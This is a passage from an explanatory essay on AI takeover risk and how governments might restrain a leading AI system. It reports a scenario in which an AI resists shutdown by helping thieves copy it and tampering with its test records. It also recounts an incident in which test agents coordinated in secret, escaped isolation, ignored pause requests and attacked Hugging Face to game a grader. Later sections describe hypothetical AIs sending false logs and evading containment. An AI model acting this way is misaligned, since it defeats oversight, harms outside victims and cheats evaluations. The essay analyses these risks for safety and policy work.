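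The same forecasting group, AI Futures Project, has since explored such a world in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two American competitors only one month behind. Agent-4 again turns against its makers. Expecting them to shut it down, it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and that copy allies with the leading Chinese system. But one of the American competitors has built Elara-3, an AI that is on people's side. Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other in tests, and the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has tampered with its records. The president still finds them worrying enough to order Agent-4's shutdown.

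By then Agent-4 has copies elsewhere. It publishes its own weights and offers to help governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The two misaligned systems still put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and they expect Elara-3 to outgrow them. They therefore settle for a bargain in which people keep Earth and a quarter of the rest of the universe.

A loyal rival prevents extinction in this story, but it gets a bad deal. The misaligned systems would probably lose a war, yet they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill. Strategy-stealing fails here, as it does with a threatened disease, because Elara-3 cannot make the same threat against opponents who have nobody they would mind losing.

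The happier ending partly reflects the starting assumptions. In the scenario, alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, and its main writer is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes them seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises. He also conceded a flaw in the other ending of *AI 2027*, where people slow down and Agent-4 lets them shut it down without a fight. The team had considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, though it was not their median forecast.

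### The attack on Hugging Face

A real incident since these scenarios appeared gives some evidence on whether separate AI agents cooperate without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

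About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

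They also organised themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of the work on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group, occasionally under pressure from "recruiters". In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected a few separate escapes, but not that agents would help others when they gained nothing themselves.

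The agents in the group did not always act together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. It also describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The agents were trying to pass the test, a much narrower aim than taking over the world. According to Wijk and colleagues, they had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but believed that an automated grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most attacked Hugging Face to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

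Before the scale of the cooperation was public, the computer security professor Alan Woodward said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that the AI had not gone rogue and had just cheated. That fairly describes the motive, but many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway. Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This is her impression of how serious the behaviour was. In physical power, the agents were nowhere near halfway, since they controlled no factories or weapons.

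### How long it took to notice

The timeline, which uses dates from OpenAI's technical report, is a reason to doubt that people or rival systems would spot a takeover early.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access |
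| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide not to stop the test |
| 4–5 July | The agents overload a shared service, and OpenAI finds that someone has taken control of it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that AI agents have attacked it |
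| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection 69 days after the first note and nine days after the break-in began. It had seen parts of the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The OpenAI leaders responsible for security incidents did not know about the message board when they responded to the July outage.

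Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. This supports part of the hopeful view, since it shows that outsiders can detect an attack on their own systems even if the attacker's developer has missed it. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after the announcement to ask whether OpenAI was affected. OpenAI understood the connection only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

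The agents did not act as a check on one another. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, calculate that about 10 per cent, roughly 50 agents, refused to join the attack, but none reported it to a person. Refusing does little to stop an attack if the agent doesn't also report it. Between three and six agents considered contacting a human, and some of those only wanted to trick someone into giving up secrets.

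The investigation was an early, small example of the problem Cotra describes with Claude. The investigators had six days to examine more than a million entries, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. As long as several companies have comparable models, investigators can in principle check one model's analysis with another company's model. If one company were years ahead, there might be no other model good enough for this.

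### Why copies are weak evidence about rivals

About 95 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of one unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained models to work in teams on some tasks, and it believes the agents carried this behaviour over to situations where it had forbidden contact. The agents shared a working environment, could easily interpret each other's messages, and were mostly looking for a way to cheat the same test. An agent rarely lost much by helping an unfamiliar one, since many of them had no way to succeed without cheating.

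Systems from rival developers would have little of this in common. They would be trained differently, work for competing owners and often have conflicting tasks. An American and a Chinese military AI might spend years practising against each other. We can therefore learn a good deal from the incident about whether many copies of one company's model can act as one system, but much less about whether Claude would cooperate with GPT.

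It also doesn't show that they would act separately. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, which could give many of them similar reasons to escape human control, even if their final goals differ. OpenAI also found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents suggested, so they might have accepted an agent from another company on the message board too. But the same trust would make an alliance easy to infiltrate, since a loyal system could pose as a member and report the plan.

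Experiments could provide much better evidence. Researchers could place models from several developers in one simulated network, give them conflicting tasks, let one propose a forbidden plan, and count how many of the others join, refuse or warn a person. The most important comparison would be between how often a model reports a rival's plan and how often it reports a plan from a copy of itself. If it reported rivals more often, that would directly support the hopeful view, though a capable model might recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would.

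### Are many equal powers safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people should prefer many superintelligences to one. They imagine that each new system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned with human values. If one system defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be aligned, whereas if a large number share power, about a tenth of them will be. People could also join a coalition, much as small states gain influence through alliances with larger ones.

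Their argument holds only if those aligned systems are strong enough to protect people. How many systems that takes depends on the balance between attack and defence. Suppose there are three equally powerful systems, each independently aligned or misaligned. The table gives the chance that people are safe under different assumptions.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system rules | Three systems, one aligned is enough | Three systems, two must be aligned | Three systems, all must be aligned |
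|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

If one loyal system can protect people, as Elara-3 more or less does, three systems are always safer than one. They are always more dangerous than one if any misaligned system can destroy the world by itself. If a majority must be loyal, having three helps only when each is more likely than not to be aligned. A loyal tenth of the systems might therefore protect very few people if the other nine-tenths allied.

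The figures also change if the systems tend to be aligned or misaligned together. If every developer uses the same flawed training method, all three systems may be misaligned for the same reason. In the extreme case, where they are always all aligned or all misaligned, every column shows the same figure as it would for a single system. Having several companies improves the odds only to the extent that their methods differ.

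War is another danger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that systems of equal strength might fight for a long time without a winner, and that bystanders could die even if many of the systems were friendly. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on one ruler might be safer. They think one ruler probably isn't safer, but they do not estimate how likely the wars are.

Cotra sees a different problem with keeping several companies equally advanced. A tight race leaves each of them less time to make its systems safe, and outsiders would find it hard to keep the companies level. She is more interested in two rules. One would require AI companies to sell anyone access to every model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train a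 model to do otherwise. An independent body would have to verify that companies follow both rules.

The sales rule would make it much harder for a company to build up a hidden lead, and competitors could use the leader's model to speed up their own research. But criminals would also get stronger models sooner, unless the rule allowed some safeguards. A customer who bought a misaligned model would gain no protection from it, since the copy might share the original's goals. A misaligned model could also pretend to accept the rule about obeying the law, pass inspection, and break the law later. Both rules are better suited to restraining a company's leaders than a misaligned AI. Restraining the AI would take a rival system that did not share its flaws.

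## What governments could do before one system pulls ahead

Governments can try to restrain the leading AI system without relying on a rival system. While the leading system still runs in data centres that its developer owns, a state can regulate the companies on its own territory, threaten to sabotage a foreign project, try to build the strongest system itself, or agree with other states on limits for everyone. For each option, an analyst has to ask whether states would see the danger in time, whether they could act, and whether the result would last.

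### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Suppose one state is about to build an AI vastly better than anyone else's. Other states would be in danger if it lost control of the AI and at its mercy if it kept control, so its rivals have a reason to disable the project either way. A state that understands this should not start one. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this situation, which resembles mutual nuclear deterrence.

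A rival could escalate in five steps:

1. spy on the developer's messages, staff and buildings;
2. sabotage the project secretly, for instance by corrupting training data or making chips fail more often;
3. attack data centres or their power plants openly with cyberweapons;
4. attack them physically;
5. widen the conflict to many data centres, or threaten targets unrelated to AI.

The leader would struggle to protect itself. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another what would provoke each step of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They model the last measure on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

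Secret sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the victim may mistake an attack for a software fault. This makes retaliation less likely, but a developer that blames a fault will fix it and continue. Sabotage deters only if the victim knows or strongly suspects that a rival will do it again.

States would also need to know what they were forbidding. Unlike a missile launch, an AI lead can grow gradually, with no single month's progress seeming to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues respond that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, and that inspectors could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. But inspectors would still need a rule for identifying dangerous research, and rivals would have to agree on it before a crisis.

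The danger is also hard to see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about espionage, and think one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But a spy who reads the staff's messages learns only what the staff know. At OpenAI, 69 days passed from the first note between its agents to the discovery that they had attacked Hugging Face.

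An attack on data centres destroys chips but may leave the algorithms and copies of the model intact. The triple-risk paper predicts that algorithms will improve until developers can build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave no obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors, which could check code without revealing it, might help then, but they call the idea speculative. AI research still needs many chips for experiments, so sabotage would probably hurt a leader more today than later.

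The most serious objection is the risk of war, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The triple-risk paper finds it hard to imagine either country attacking the other to stop research that looks harmless, and expects many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence. It also says a state might accept the risk of nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. A threat to attack is therefore least believable early on, when carrying it out would be safest and most useful.

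Even successful sabotage mostly delays the leader. If the leader is three months ahead and loses three months of work, it is level with its rival but still has its staff, its methods and most of its chips. The saboteur would have to keep attacking, and the developer would learn from each attack.

### Racing to be first

Some people see the danger instead as a reason for their own country to win. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the same year that superintelligence would bring complete military dominance, so democracies could not let China get it first. He also argued that a country could use part of a comfortable lead to make its systems safe, but would risk losing if it slowed down in a close race.

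Anthropic wants America to stay ahead, mainly by restricting China's access to chips. It argues that export controls have worked very well, and that Chinese developers have stayed close through talent, loopholes in the controls and large-scale distillation of American models. Anthropic would profit from such a policy, though that does not make the argument wrong. Keeping a general lead is a more modest aim than trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible.

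*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the case for racing, which assumes that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. If these assumptions hold, China has as much reason to stop an American project as America has to start one. The paper cites a war game about such a race in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

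They consider three ways a racing state could avoid being attacked:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean. In that case they are not racing, and there is no need to beat them.
- It might hide the project, but data centres, electricity use and the movements of researchers are hard to conceal.
- Its rivals might expect to win, but only if the race is very close, which leaves nobody the comfortable lead that was supposed to pay for safety.

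Good security doesn't solve the problem. If spies can steal the research, rivals keep up. If they can't, rivals have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even if nobody attacked. The first is that developers could lose control of the system. A decisive advantage is most likely if AI improves extremely fast, and that would also give researchers the least time to work out how to control it. The second is that, if the developers did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country and could end the democracy the race was meant to defend.

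This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a government to race for dominance, but it applies less well to a company that pulls ahead for commercial reasons while governments still doubt that superintelligence is possible. No state would attack in that case, because none would see a threat. A commercial lead of this kind may be the more dangerous route to a decisive advantage.

### Why states might hold back

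People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

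Let *p* be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

10*p* > 1 + *p*, so *p* > 1/9.

A state should therefore hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

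The answer depends heavily on the value of racing against a rival that holds back, which was set at 2. If a government values that outcome at 9, holding back is better only if it is more than 50 per cent confident that its rival will do the same. At 12, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The two sides of this debate mostly disagree about this value, which has to include the chances of war and of losing control.

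In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States races to build superintelligence despite the danger. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system if it builds one, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds one. An agreement would reverse that choice only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

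The triple-risk paper doubts that China is racing, at least judging by its public behaviour. The United States talks about winning but has allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips under certain conditions. The paper warns that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one, and that the United States might then lose the race, trigger a war or lose control of its own AI.

One proposal is for states to share what they learn about making AI safe, even with rivals. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Such sharing requires no inspections, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. But it would not slow the leader, and it helps only if researchers find methods that work and developers use them.

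### What an agreement would have to verify

To limit the training of powerful AI, states would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether anyone is running a hidden project. They would also want to learn this without exposing their own secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much.

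Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence would be easier for states to control than most AI, because it would need enormous data centres that states could keep separate from the computers their armed forces use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also describes workable verification methods, but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. An agreement is therefore more likely to cover the training of the largest models than the robots and drones those models might later control.

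*AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, shows what a full agreement might look like. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The two countries declare their AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Developers publish their research, including algorithms and training methods, but customers' conversations stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes the central rule: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." If one side dislikes what it sees, the two discuss whether to ban it.

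Daniel Kokotajlo argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if government auditors came once a month, a company could do something dangerous as soon as they left. If it had to publish its activity logs in real time, rival companies and foreign governments could spot a violation at once. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

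That leaves about 1 per cent of the world's computing power for cheating. Kokotajlo's team considered a case in which China hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that the project would be too slow to overtake the open projects within a few years. If such a small project could reach superintelligence in two years, he argues, then without an agreement the big developers could get there in months, which would make today's situation even more dangerous.

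This shows that the agreement may be better than nothing, but not that it would last until 2040. A hidden project would need only to outpace open projects that had agreed to go slowly, and it could use all the algorithms they published. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, expresses concern about this point because the argument depends on guesses about how many chips a hidden project would need.

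### What happens if the agreement breaks down

Plan A slows the improvement of software but lets countries go on building data centres. Tom Davidson describes the danger of this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. In the scenario, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold ones, so the explosion would be

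5 × 5 = 25 times faster in 2033, and

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times faster in 2040.

An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040. The agreement would delay the danger but leave less time to respond if it failed. The review of Plan A replies that speed may not matter most, because people would know more by then about how to align AI, which might make even a fast explosion safer.

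Plan A includes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. New American chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Each country would also build its new data centres within the other's reach, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If one side cheated, the other could destroy the cheater's new computing power without bombing the cheater's home territory.

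Davidson doubts that a state would do this. The logic of nuclear deterrence would discourage China from enforcing the agreement. If the United States cheated and China destroyed its data centres, the United States would destroy China's in return, and both economies would suffer terribly. The attack probably wouldn't win China the race either, because the Americans could copy their best model elsewhere first. The threat works only if China is convinced that an intelligence explosion would endanger everyone, and stays convinced through changes of leadership.

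He also thinks a few days' hesitation could be fatal, so he considers letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would be hard to reconcile with any promise to keep people in charge of military decisions, and it would give AI systems the power to wreck much of the world's industry. Davidson leans towards capping chips and factories at first and letting software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power for a sudden race, though software is easier to steal than a data centre.

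Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* notes that the project's own assessment lists important work on inspections and monitoring that nobody has started or is behind schedule. Friedman adds that states would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at only 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe.

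Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal with China. He suggests making them limit research and training to 20 per cent of their computing power, down from perhaps half today, and use the rest to serve customers. He guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. China might catch up a little, but he expects its developers to slow down too, because they copy so much from American ones.

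### Where governments stand in late 2026

Diplomacy has moved slowly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to create a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Axios described it as a channel for AI incidents and reported that the two countries had also announced a regular dialogue.

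Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remain.

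The US government has acted faster at home. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a June executive order that called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. By its own terms, the order creates no licensing requirement, but the article concludes that the government now has a licensing system in practice.

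Britain wants an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

| Measure | Status | Could it slow a leader? |
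|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | Announced in September | No, but it could help the two countries respond sooner |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Spoken agreement, according to Bessent | No, although it could make AI-controlled weapons less common |
| US access before release | Voluntary | It could delay a release, but not research inside the company |
| Export-control order against Anthropic | In force for 19 days in June | It stopped the use of two models, but the government has not used this power to stop training |
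| Manchester Compact | Proposal for 2027 | Only if states add limits to the checks and disclosures |

The American measures concern models that a company wants to release, but a developer in the decisive-advantage scenario might keep its best system to itself. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an unreleased research model, so a review before release would not have covered them. Blocking a release can even extend the leading company's advantage, because it also keeps the model from rivals. The company loses income but may still be able to use the model for research.

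The June order still shows that the US government can make a leading developer obey quickly. To slow a leader, the government would have to apply similar force to training and internal use. Some people in the industry support such powers. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast in August that 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

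### Would governments be fast enough?

Suppose a lead "matures" when nobody can stop the leading system any more, and count the months from the first sign that the lead is growing. Governments are in time if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time for the lead to mature.

Recent events give a rough idea of some of these times. METR's staff needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up its research, and OpenAI's 69 days were about as long. Two and a half months is a reasonable allowance for a developer's own government to notice, and four for a foreign one. Washington and Beijing took about four months to go from inconclusive talks to a channel for AI safety. A treaty with inspections would surely take longer, so the example allows a year to negotiate it and another to install the equipment. The remaining figures are guesses.

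| Response | Notice | Decide | Act | Total | Lead matures in 3 months | In 12 months | In 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government halts the project | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 month late | 8 months to spare | 32 months to spare |
| Foreign government sabotages it | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 months late | 4 months to spare | 28 months to spare |
| States conclude a verified agreement | 4 | 12 | 12 | 28 | 25 months late | 16 months late | 8 months to spare |

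If one system has a three-month lead, any government response comes too late. If the lead is twelve months, a government can still use force or the law, but diplomacy that starts at the first warning fails. There is time to negotiate from scratch only if the lead takes several years to mature.

Preparation changes these results more than speed in a crisis does. If inspectors already worked inside the company and the law already specified what would trigger a halt, the home government might take two weeks to notice, one to decide and one to act. The total, about a month, would be short enough even for the three-month lead. If states had already negotiated the main terms of the agreement and tested the monitoring equipment, they might take four months to notice, three to decide and three to act. Those ten months would still fit within the twelve-month lead.

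A halt also has to last, because a 19-day pause like the order against Anthropic would delay a dangerous project by only 19 days. A long halt of one company would let its nearest American rival, which is at most a few months behind, take the lead. If the United States halted all its companies for eight months, the best Chinese developers could catch up, unless they slowed down, as Kokotajlo expects. That would remove the leader's advantage but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system, so other countries would have to join the halt before it ended.

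## What governments could do once a takeover attempt has begun

A halt works through the developer, which may no longer control its system once a takeover attempt has begun. A government would then have to notice the attack, work out who was behind it, decide what to do, contain the system and repair the damage. If it contained the system within the attack time *A* in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's formula, it could defeat the system without help from a rival AI.

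### Noticing the attack

Specialists call a takeover attempt a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer keep an AI system within limits. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and developers do not agree on which signs would give early warning. Detection depends mostly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and open-weight models may go unmonitored.

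Developers can be slow to notice even when they are watching, as OpenAI was in the 69 days before the Hugging Face discovery. A more capable system could also falsify what its owner sees. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, describes a hypothetical commercial hacking agent that spends several weeks breaking into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, while sending its owner false logs.

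The victims might notice first, as Hugging Face did, but each sees only its own break-in. Somebody therefore has to collect the reports and recognise that the same attacker is behind them. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider making such reports compulsory, and to set up channels through which employees of AI companies can safely raise an alarm.

### Working out who is responsible

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on what American officials might do once a takeover attempt has begun. RAND ran the scenario, called Robot Insurgency, four times, starting in spring 2025. Each run was a two-hour table-top game with different players, who took the roles of the president's most senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

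The game opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems in the United States. In Los Angeles, 26 people die. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent further attacks. A week later in the game, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown. The players then have to advise the president again.

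The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they saw an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government can't easily do all of these, because mobilising against China would antagonise the partner it needs most if the attacker turned out to be an AI.

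A hostile AI could exploit this by making its attack look as if it came from China. The players' best answer was to look for steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for this kind of emergency. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 could become one.

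A game like this is good at revealing which questions officials would ask and what they would find missing. For example, players in every run wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but did not know which ones, or whether the government could do it. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Four different groups also had trouble with attribution, which suggests that the problem wasn't peculiar to one set of players.

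The game can't show how likely such an attack is or whether any response would work. Many players thought a rogue AI might be nearly impossible to stop, but the scenario's writers had already decided that it had spread around the world. The attack also followed a script, so the AI never adapted to what the players did. And the players learned for certain that an AI was responsible, which a real government might not find out for months, if ever.

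### Deciding to act

Governments that know an AI is responsible still have to decide how drastic their response should be. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, sort incidents by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still end it, though perhaps with great difficulty. A "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in the case of human extinction.

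All three might look alike in their first days. A takeover may harm nobody at first, so a government that waits for serious damage could miss its best chance to stop it. But shutting down hospitals and banks over a false alarm will make it harder for the government to act the next time. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety policies contain no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency.

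Governments also lack the legal power to act quickly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to stop an escaped AI tomorrow by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so fast enough. If the companies involved refused to help, the realistic option would be to seek a court order.

Kelly (2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*) reported in September that members of Britain's House of Lords had called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI. The government refused within days. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). It reasoned that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model still ran abroad (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel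 Kokotajlo sympathised, telling reporters that one country's off switch would not be workable without the AI providers and the whole infrastructure behind it (Monitor, 2026, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*).

That is a good objection to relying on a British switch alone, but it doesn't justify going without one. If the dangerous system were running in a British data centre, Britain might be the only country that could reach it in time. In November the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took the opposite view to the government. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), their report, lists a "power to stop" and controls on how companies use AI internally among ten gaps in the country's approach.

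American politicians have made similar proposals. The same month, California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a bill that would give the federal government a comparable power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that neither is law yet, and that the published summaries do not specify what evidence would justify an order. A usable rule would specify an observable trigger, such as a model operating outside its test environment, and the official who has to act on it.

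### Containing a system that people can still find

The gentlest ways to contain a system are also the fastest, but they depend most on the developer. Colgan and colleagues rank the options from gentlest to most drastic and explain how each could fail.

| Measure | Who has to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Developer or the company using it | The system hides what it is doing |
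| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | Developer, cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the building | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses, or nobody can reach them |
| Force network companies to cut it off | Network and data-centre companies | One missed connection is enough |
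| Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or it has moved abroad |

Cutting off grid power would not be enough to shut down a data centre, because data centres have their own generators and batteries. In two recent events, this backup supply kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Officials would also have to get the operator to turn off the backup supply, or send people into the building to do it.

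The failures in the table could easily happen together, because a capable system has reason to hide its activity, collect spare passwords and mislead the people who might order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues therefore see a complete breakdown of the ladder as something a hostile system would try to arrange, rather than as bad luck. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system that runs on identifiable machines and can't move quickly.

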